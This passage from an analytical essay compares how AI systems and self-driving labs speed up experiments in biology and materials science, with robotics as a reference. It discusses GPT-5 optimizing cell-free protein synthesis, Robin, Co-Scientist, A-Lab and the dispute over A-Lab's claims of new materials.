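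Blekhman wrote a few weeks after *Nature* published papers on two AI systems for biology in May 2026. He uses the time formula, which he calls Amdahl's law. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project, doing them 100 times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%.

Many of the delays Blekhman lists have nothing to do with cells or animals. A successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award. Ethics approvals, contracts between universities and peer review take many more months. Suppose a project spends 15 months waiting for a grant, 12 months on mice, and three months on reading, planning and analysis. Only the 12 months on mice are set by biology. Doing the reading, planning and analysis instantly would cut the total from 30 months to 27. A grant decision within four weeks, which he suggests, would cut it to 16.

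Blekhman's best example is Capable, a start-up that says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. It has its own animal facility, protocols approved in advance, and veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from reorganizing the laboratory, not from AI. But the example also helps Amodei's case, because it shows that much of the usual delay can be avoided without speeding up any biological process. An AI that did everything a biologist does could recommend the same reorganization, though people would still have to pay for it and carry it out.

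The two writers also measure different things. Blekhman asks how much sooner one project finishes, while Amodei asks how many discoveries the whole field makes. The field could make ten times as many discoveries a year by running ten times as many projects at once, but it would need ten times the laboratory space unless better choices made each project more likely to succeed.

They also have different AI systems in mind. Blekhman describes current ones and expects AI to transform science eventually. A commenter in the forum thread *How AI could slow scientific progress* similarly complains that another skeptical essay discusses AI much like the language models of July 2025 while claiming to answer people who predict something very different.

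People still disagree about how much better an AI could be at choosing experiments. A commenter on Blekhman's post suggests that whenever a laboratory tests an AI's top-ranked drug candidates, it should also test two or three that the AI ranked lower. If the top-ranked candidates succeed no more often than the others over many such experiments, the ranking isn't saving any laboratory work.

### GPT-5 in an automated laboratory

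Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, nutrients, salts and the contents of broken-open cells. It needs no living cells, so it suits fast experiments. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes how OpenAI connected its model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in Boston run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to make a green fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible.

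GPT-5 chose the ingredients and amounts, interpreted the results and planned the next round. Machines dispensed the liquids, incubated the plates and measured how brightly each mixture glowed. People wrote the programs that controlled the equipment, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and bought new ones that GPT-5 suggested. They also tested the best recipes by hand in small tubes.

Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates, and only two plates had a serious design error. The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 of the best published one, though the $698 comes from another laboratory's published figures, not a side-by-side test. It's hard to say how much of the improvement was due to GPT-5. Results jumped in the fourth round, when the researchers gave it internet access, data analysis tools and the published recipe, but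 they had also just improved the DNA and the cell extract.

The reactions usually incubated for 20 hours. Six incubations in a row would take five days, or less than 3% of the six months. Even the last three rounds, which took two months, averaged about 20 days each. Hundreds of plates had to pass through shared equipment, and people kept changing the process between rounds. If a laboratory could incubate each round's plates all at once and do everything else instantly, it could finish about 36 times as fast before reaction time became the limit. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that in much of life science "the bottleneck is iteration", and here incubation took up only a small part of each iteration.

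Better measurement also made each experiment more informative. In the first round, GPT-5 noted that copies of the same mixture gave very different yields, with a typical spread of more than 40% of the average. People then diluted some ingredients and changed others so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, which reduced the spread to 17% on a typical plate. Distinguishing two recipes whose yields differ by 10% takes about 250 copies of each at a spread of 40%, but only 45 at 17%, according to the sample-size formula adapted to yields.

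The project offers less support for AI's ability to pick good experiments in advance. In the first three rounds, a second AI model, acting as a senior scientist, scored GPT-5's designs, and the laboratory used the scores to choose which ones to run. Some of the best recipes came from designs with low scores, and costs kept falling in the next two rounds, when the laboratory chose among valid designs at random. Smith and colleagues couldn't establish that the scoring had helped.

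### Robin and Co-Scientist

People did all the laboratory work for the two systems in the *Nature* papers. FutureHouse, a nonprofit research laboratory, built one of them, Robin. As input, Ghareeb and colleagues gave Robin the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten ways the disease might work, and chose to test the idea that cells supporting the retina had become worse at clearing debris. It then reviewed about 400 papers and ranked 30 drugs that might help.

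People tested five of the top candidates. They treated cells with each drug for an hour, added tiny beads, waited three hours, and measured how many beads the cells had swallowed. Robin analyzed the data, suggested a follow-up experiment on gene activity, and proposed more drugs. People tested ten of these. The best was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug already used in Japan.

Blekhman says Robin did its reading and reasoning in hours. *FlowSearch* (2025), a paper on AI research systems, puts the whole project at roughly ten weeks. The two drug tests and the gene experiment would have involved about 12 hours of waiting for cells to respond, less than 1% of the ten weeks. Much of the rest presumably went into growing cells, obtaining drugs, preparing samples and writing the paper. Robin produced only outlines of experiments, so scientists had to work out the detailed steps. They also used beads instead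 of the retinal cell fragments Robin had suggested, because beads were available.

Robin's analysis of the results was fast but not fully reliable. It found that ripasudil increased the cells' uptake of beads 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Both analyses found that the drug worked, but a biologist deciding whether to spend months on animal tests would want to know which figure was right. Robin can run the same analysis ten times and look for agreement, which reduces random errors but not errors that all ten runs share.

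FutureHouse (2025) later reported that tests in retinal cells taken directly from human tissue confirmed the results. The treatments still need preclinical and clinical trials, according to a press release on Nature Asia.

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents that propose, criticize and rank hypotheses. In one project, it looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. Cancer specialists chose five of its top 30 suggestions, and three of those inhibited leukemia cells in laboratory tests. Of three further drugs with no earlier evidence against this cancer, one worked. Four successes out of eight is promising, but the specialists made the final choices, and without results for lower-ranked drugs it is unclear how much the AI's ranking contributed.

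One of the successful drugs, binimetinib, inhibited most of the leukemia cell lines at very low concentrations. But it had shown little benefit on its own in an earlier trial on patients who had already had many treatments. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, and only another trial can show whether that works.

In Co-Scientist's most striking result, researchers asked it how certain mobile pieces of DNA, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, spread among species of bacteria. Within two days, it proposed the explanation that the researchers had found but not yet published. *Scientific slop*, a review of AI in genomics, says that reaching this hypothesis had taken years by conventional means. That comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because the researchers gave it a question they already knew to be a good one, and the years had also produced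 experimental evidence that the explanation was correct. Starting with the right hypothesis might have saved them some experiments, but they would still have needed to run the ones that confirmed it.

### Five comparisons with robotics

A single robot trial is much faster than most biological experiments.

| Experiment | Time to a result |
|---|---|
| One robot trial and reset | 90 seconds to 2 minutes |
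| A drug and beads on retinal cells | 4 hours |
| A cell-free protein mixture | usually 20 hours |
| An experiment that requires growing cells | days to weeks |
| A rubber fingertip in normal use | 1 month |
| An animal experiment | months or more |
| An experiment on people | often years |

One trial is rarely enough to answer a question, though. Distinguishing a policy that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 85% of the time takes about 60 hours on one robot, which is longer than the incubation time for a round of the protein reactions.

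Cell and chemical experiments are much easier to run in parallel than robot trials. A Ginkgo plate holds 78 mixtures in four copies each, or 312 reactions, which incubate for 20 hours. A robot arm that needs 90 seconds per trial completes 800 trials in that time, so one arm outpaces one plate. But a second plate is far cheaper than a second arm, and nobody has to reset it. Its main cost is the ingredients, which the reaction uses up. The slowest biological experiments, those on animals and patients, are also among the hardest to run in large numbers. A larger mouse study needs more breeding and care, and Blekhman says that recruiting people for a clinical study takes years.

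Robots are easier to simulate than cells. Engineers know a robot's dimensions and motors because they designed them, whereas nobody has a complete list of a cell's parts and how they interact. AI can predict some of this, such as the shapes of proteins. Amodei points out that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts them far better than decades of careful physical modeling did. For most other questions, biologists use a simpler physical experiment as a stand-in, such as testing on cells instead of a patient. These stand-ins have their own sim-to-real gap. GPT-5's cheapest recipe produced 3.04 grams of protein per liter in tubes but only 0.29 on the plates where the laboratory had screened it. Of the six best recipes, the one with the highest yield on plates came fifth in tubes, though the differences in tubes were small enough to be due to chance.

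Laboratory instruments often make automatic success checks easier in biology. A machine can measure the glow of a green protein directly, without relying on the kind of camera images that models in FailBench often misjudged. But the glow, or the number of beads a cell has swallowed, may not be what the researcher ultimately cares about. A trial in which a robot puts a mug on a shelf tests the task itself, while an increase in the number of beads a retinal cell swallows doesn't show whether a patient will see better.

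Biology has clearer examples than robotics of products that speed up their own field's testing. Most of the discoveries on Amodei's list are research tools, including microscopes, gene sequencing and CRISPR, and each made later experiments faster or more informative. Cheaper cell-free protein helps on a smaller scale, since the same budget pays for more tests. Most drugs don't speed up testing. Robots that reset tables speed up testing in robotics, and robots can also work in biology. In Ginkgo's laboratory, robotic arms already move the plates between the track and the instruments. If robots could also prepare the ingredients and load the supplies, they would take over most of the routine work that people did there, but the plates would still need 20 hours in the incubator.

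## The same argument about materials science

Materials scientists look for solids with useful properties, such as a battery material that charges faster or an alloy that withstands more heat. Computers now propose such materials far faster than laboratories can make them. Google DeepMind's GNoME has predicted up to 2.2 million new stable crystals, about 11 times as many as the main database of known inorganic crystals contains, according to *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). *From prediction to realization*, a review of AI for inorganic materials, says laboratories have made only several hundred of the millions of structures that AI has identified. Even before GNoME, *High Throughput Synthesis As an Enabling Capability for Materials and Interface Discovery* (Gregoire, 2019) called synthesis "a primary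 bottleneck".

A crystal prediction usually covers whether the compound would be stable, but not which powders to mix or how hot to bake them. Finding that out can take weeks to years of trial and error, according to Berkeley Lab's *New AI Modeling Approach Accelerates the Development of Advanced Materials*. Atoms move more slowly through solids than through liquids, so two powders that should react may barely do so, and heating them often yields a mixture of unexpected compounds.

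After making a new compound, researchers still have to test it. If a battery material has to survive 1,000 cycles of charging and discharging, and each cycle takes four hours, the test takes five and a half months, however quickly someone found the recipe.

### One cycle in a self-driving laboratory

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) lists a free-roaming robot from 2020, which took over a researcher's tasks, among the forerunners of today's self-driving laboratories. The best-known example for solid powders is A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes its cycle in detail.

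The cycle begins with a target compound that calculations predict to be stable. Software trained on more than 33,000 published procedures looks for similar known compounds and proposes up to five sets of starting powders. A second model proposes the heating temperature. A machine weighs out the powders and mixes them with ethanol for nine minutes, and the slurry dries in a small crucible. A robot arm loads up to eight crucibles into one of four furnaces.

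The furnace warms slowly to 300 °C, over about two hours and 20 minutes, because some ingredients would evaporate if they got hot before reacting. Going on to 1,000 °C would take another 47 minutes. The samples stay at full temperature for four hours, then cool on their own until an arm can remove them. After ten more minutes of cooling, they are ready for grinding and an eight-minute X-ray scan. Software uses the scan to identify the compounds in each sample. A batch is therefore in the furnace for at least seven hours, not counting cooling, while mixing and scanning take 17 minutes per sample.

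If the target makes up more than half of a sample, the search for that target ends. Otherwise, the software repeats a failed recipe 300 °C lower to identify which intermediate compounds form, then raises the temperature in steps of 100 °C. It uses the results to pick new powders that avoid unhelpful intermediates. It also records every reaction between two compounds, and the published run recorded 88. If a new recipe produces the same intermediates as one that has already failed, the software doesn't test it at higher temperatures, since it can infer the outcome. For some targets, this removed up to 80% of the possible experiments.

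Instant thinking would hardly shorten a seven-hour furnace run, but inferences like these make some furnace runs unnecessary.

The published run used four furnaces and completed 353 experiments in 17 days, or about 21 a day. When A-Lab opened, Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab* reported a capacity of up to 200 a day with eight furnaces. Four furnaces hold 32 samples, so at 21 a day each place was used only about once every 37 hours, and many places must have been empty or waiting. One reason may be that the laboratory chose a single temperature for each target so that its recipes could share a furnace, but each target had at most five initial recipes to fill a furnace's eight places.

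### The claim of 41 new materials

The paper first appeared in *Nature* in November 2023 as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. It reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. With some human help, the total rose to 43.

Leslie Schoop of Princeton University, Robert Palgrave of University College London and their colleagues examined all 43 and concluded in March 2024 that none was new. They admired the robotics and the choice of recipes, and mostly criticized the step that identified each sample.

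That step relies on X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays at particular angles, producing a pattern of peaks, and software looks for the mixture of compounds whose combined peaks best match the measured pattern. Two compounds can have almost the same pattern, for example when one is an *ordered* version of the other, *disordered* compound. In the ordered crystal, magnesium and nickel atoms might occupy separate positions, while in the disordered one they share the same positions at random. The databases that supplied A-Lab's targets contain only ordered crystals, because the calculations behind them can't represent a position that is part magnesium and part nickel. Many targets were therefore ordered versions of disordered compounds that chemists already knew.

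Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36 compounds that the A-Lab paper originally counted as full successes. For 24, the data contained no evidence of the predicted ordering. For 18, the calculated pattern fitted the measured one too poorly to support any conclusion. For eight, the A-Lab team had replaced the predicted structure with a disordered one to get a better fit. Three were correctly identified but already known.

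One target contained magnesium, nickel and oxygen. Ordered atoms would have produced an extra peak near 21 degrees in the diffraction pattern, but there was none. The spacing of the atoms matched a disordered mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide that chemists have studied for years. Five other targets were probably variants of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published graphs, and they don't claim that their own identifications are definitive. Their main objection doesn't depend on those identifications. It is that A-Lab looked for evidence that the target was present without also testing whether known compounds could explain the same pattern.

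Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, accepted part of this. They said that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the software's training data by mistake, which left 40. After reanalyzing the patterns by hand, with outside reviewers checking the work, they confirmed 36 and classed four as inconclusive. (The critics' count of full successes was also 36, by coincidence.) The original paper's title now says "inorganic" instead of "novel".

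The corrected claim is that A-Lab made 36 of 57 target compounds, not that it discovered them. A disordered version of a target counts as a success, so the claim is consistent with the critics' view that many of the products were known. A-Lab was still useful for finding recipes. Thirty of the 36 compounds came from recipes based on published procedures, and the other six came from later rounds of testing.

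### A fast loop with a weak check

The experiments took 17 days, while the correction came more than two years after the paper. If a specialist needs an hour to check each X-ray pattern properly, keeping up with 21 samples a day would take almost three people, and 200 a day would take 25. A laboratory that skips these checks and doubles its speed also doubles the rate at which it mislabels samples.

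Some of those errors would affect later experiments, because A-Lab consults its list of reactions in each one. If the software misidentifies an intermediate, it may rule out a good recipe without testing it. A robot has the same problem when it learns from trials that its success check mislabeled.

In other cases, the measurement can't settle the question. Tin and antimony atoms have almost the same number of electrons and scatter X-rays almost equally, so diffraction can hardly show whether they are ordered or mixed at random. Repeating the scan or giving the software more time to reason wouldn't help. The laboratory needs a different instrument, much as a robot needs a force sensor when its camera can't show whether a pin is fully inserted.

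Better software can help where the data do contain the answer. *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* (2026) cites Dara, a newer program for X-ray patterns that considers several explanations of the same data. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (2026), Takahara, Nishio and colleagues used AI agents to grow thin films of a battery material. The agents looked for contrary evidence by testing conditions they predicted would fail as well as ones they predicted would succeed. After 18 experiments, they had found that good crystals form only in a narrow range, from 650 to 690 °C. An agent that tested only promising temperatures might have produced a good film without finding where the range ended.

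Other prediction tools make the same mistake about disorder as A-Lab. Juelsholt (2025), in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, says they still often present known disordered compounds as new ordered ones. He discusses Microsoft's MatterGen, whose showcase compound turned out to be disordered when researchers made it.

### How A-Lab and its rivals work now

A-Lab still runs through the night. When a rack jams or a powder runs out, the robots can't always recover, so a graduate student gets an alert and uses the laboratory's cameras to try to fix the problem from bed, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* An AI agent now interprets the results and proposes the next round of experiments, while people set the research direction. Until now, researchers could see only what went into the furnace and what came out. A new furnace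 will record reactions as they happen, so each seven-hour run should provide more information.

A second version of A-Lab works inside a sealed glovebox, which lets it handle materials that air would spoil. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) reports that this version made 352 samples of possible battery materials and measured their X-ray patterns and how well they conduct ions, though people still did part of the measuring. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026) describes the use of A-Lab to study reactions between pairs of powders. X-ray diffraction was still the main way of identifying the products.

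Companies are building similar laboratories. Radical AI, where A-Lab's director Gerbrand Ceder is chief science officer, can make and measure more than 25 alloys a day, according to Rock-Torcivia's *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (2026). She names Periodic Labs, which prominent AI researchers founded in 2025, as a competitor. A-Lab might need 12 hours for a single furnace load, but another autonomous laboratory found brighter lead-free nanoplatelets, tiny light-emitting crystals, in that time, according to StatNano's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* (2026).

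Getting the machines to carry out an AI's plan can still be difficult. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a system called AutoLabs turns a scientist's request into instructions for a laboratory robot. The robot fully carried out two of five test experiments, according to R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop*.

### Fewer experiments or faster ones

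Materials scientists have a standard measure, the *acceleration factor*, of how much a good choice of experiments helps. It is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by the number an adaptive method needs.

A researcher who picks recipes at random needs 69 experiments for an even chance of finding one in the best 1%. If an adaptive method needs 12, its acceleration factor is about 6. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists 33 published factors, which range from 1.3 to 100 with a median of about 6. They tend to be higher when there are more variables to adjust.

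Most of these factors compare the adaptive method with random choice, which is a low standard. The only one that compares it directly with people is about 1.3, because experts needed 13 or 14 simulated trials to find the best temperature for a reaction and the software needed ten. People may do worse when there are more variables. In another study that Adesiji and colleagues describe, 50 chemists and an adaptive program searched the same table of past results for the best reaction conditions. The chemists were ahead after five experiments, but the program was ahead on average by the 15th. Within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

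The factor also depends on the target level of performance. One laboratory searched for the toughest 3D-printed structure and compared its adaptive method with testing a regular grid of 600 designs. It reported factors of 18 and 56, depending on how it set the target. Only seven of the 33 factors come from new physical experiments. The rest come from replaying old data or from computer models.

Even an accurate acceleration factor doesn't measure how much time a researcher will save. Random experiments don't depend on one another, so A-Lab could bake 69 random recipes in three loads of its four furnaces if the recipes could share temperatures. Twelve adaptive experiments would take 12 loads, because each is chosen after the previous result. The adaptive search would use about a sixth of the materials but take four times as long. Choosing the 12 in three batches of four would remove the delay,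 but the choices would then be based on fewer results.

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) cites a projection that self-driving laboratories could speed up the discovery of materials and molecules 10 to 100 times. It attributes a 5- to 20-fold gain to choosing experiments better, and the rest to running them faster or for more of the day: 2-fold from robotics, 2- to 3-fold from continuous operation, and up to 100-fold from redesigning the process. In one case that was measured rather than projected, a robotic system made 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120, which is 1.7 times as fast.

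Scientific American says A-Lab iterates roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but doesn't explain how this was measured. The director of Berkeley Lab told the magazine that the job is to show that AI can double the pace of science. The two figures are compatible. If experiments take up half of a project's time and become 100 times as fast, the whole project becomes just under twice as fast.

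Robotics has few comparable figures. In the study described earlier that chose robot test conditions adaptively, 60 to 80 adaptive trials matched 100 random ones, an acceleration factor of 1.25 to 1.7. That study mapped where a policy fails rather than searching for the best policy, so its figure isn't a fair forecast for robot design. But the simulations by Adesiji and colleagues suggest one reason to expect less acceleration in robotics. In the most complicated searches, adding noise to the results sharply increased the number of experiments needed to benefit most from adaptive choice, and robot trials are very noisy.

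### Robotics, biology and materials compared

The table applies the five comparisons between robotics and biology to materials science as well.

| | Robotics | Biology | Materials science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for one experiment | About 2 minutes for a trial, months for wear | Hours for some cell tests, years for some human trials | At least 7 hours for a furnace run, months for a test of battery life |
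| Running many at once | Each trial occupies a robot and needs a reset | Easy on plates, hard with animals and patients | Easy in furnaces, which hold many samples |
| Simulation | Good for screening changes, weak at confirming small gains | Good for protein shapes, poor for whole cells or bodies | Good for screening stability, weaker at finding recipes |
| Automatic success check | Tests the real task, but cameras can miss contact | Instruments are accurate but often measure a stand-in for health | Instruments are accurate but can't always identify the compound |
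| Products that speed up the field's own tests | Robots that reset tables and repair other robots | Research tools such as CRISPR | Occasional, such as materials for better instruments |

Robotics has the shortest experiments by far. A person watching a trial can also usually tell how it turned out, whereas specialists argued for years over what A-Lab's powders were.

But short trials don't always give quick answers, because some questions take many trials to settle. A-Lab tried each recipe once, since one run was usually enough to see whether the target material was the main component of the product. One robot needs 60 hours to tell a policy with an 80% success rate from one with an 85% success rate. At the rate of its published run, A-Lab would test about 52 recipes in that time. Materials scientists also need many trials to detect small improvements in a noisy property, but they can often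 rule out a bad recipe with one sample.

Simulation is imperfect in both fields, though in different ways. A-Lab's targets had all passed a stability calculation, but the calculated values didn't clearly predict which of them the laboratory could make. Of the 17 it failed to make, 11 involved slow reactions. Szymanski and colleagues reground some of those samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, which produced two more of the targets. Berkeley Lab has since developed a model that predicts how atoms move during such reactions, which should reduce failed recipes. Robot simulations model friction and soft objects poorly.

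Robotics has its clearest advantage over materials science in the last row of the table. A new battery material doesn't help anyone find the next one, except through the data collected along the way. Robot arms already carry A-Lab's samples, and an arm that could clear a jammed rack at night would do it without anyone having to call the graduate student. Materials science can also help robotics, because better robot hands may need new materials for artificial muscle and skin. A robotics laboratory that needs one of those materials has to wait while samples are made in a furnace.
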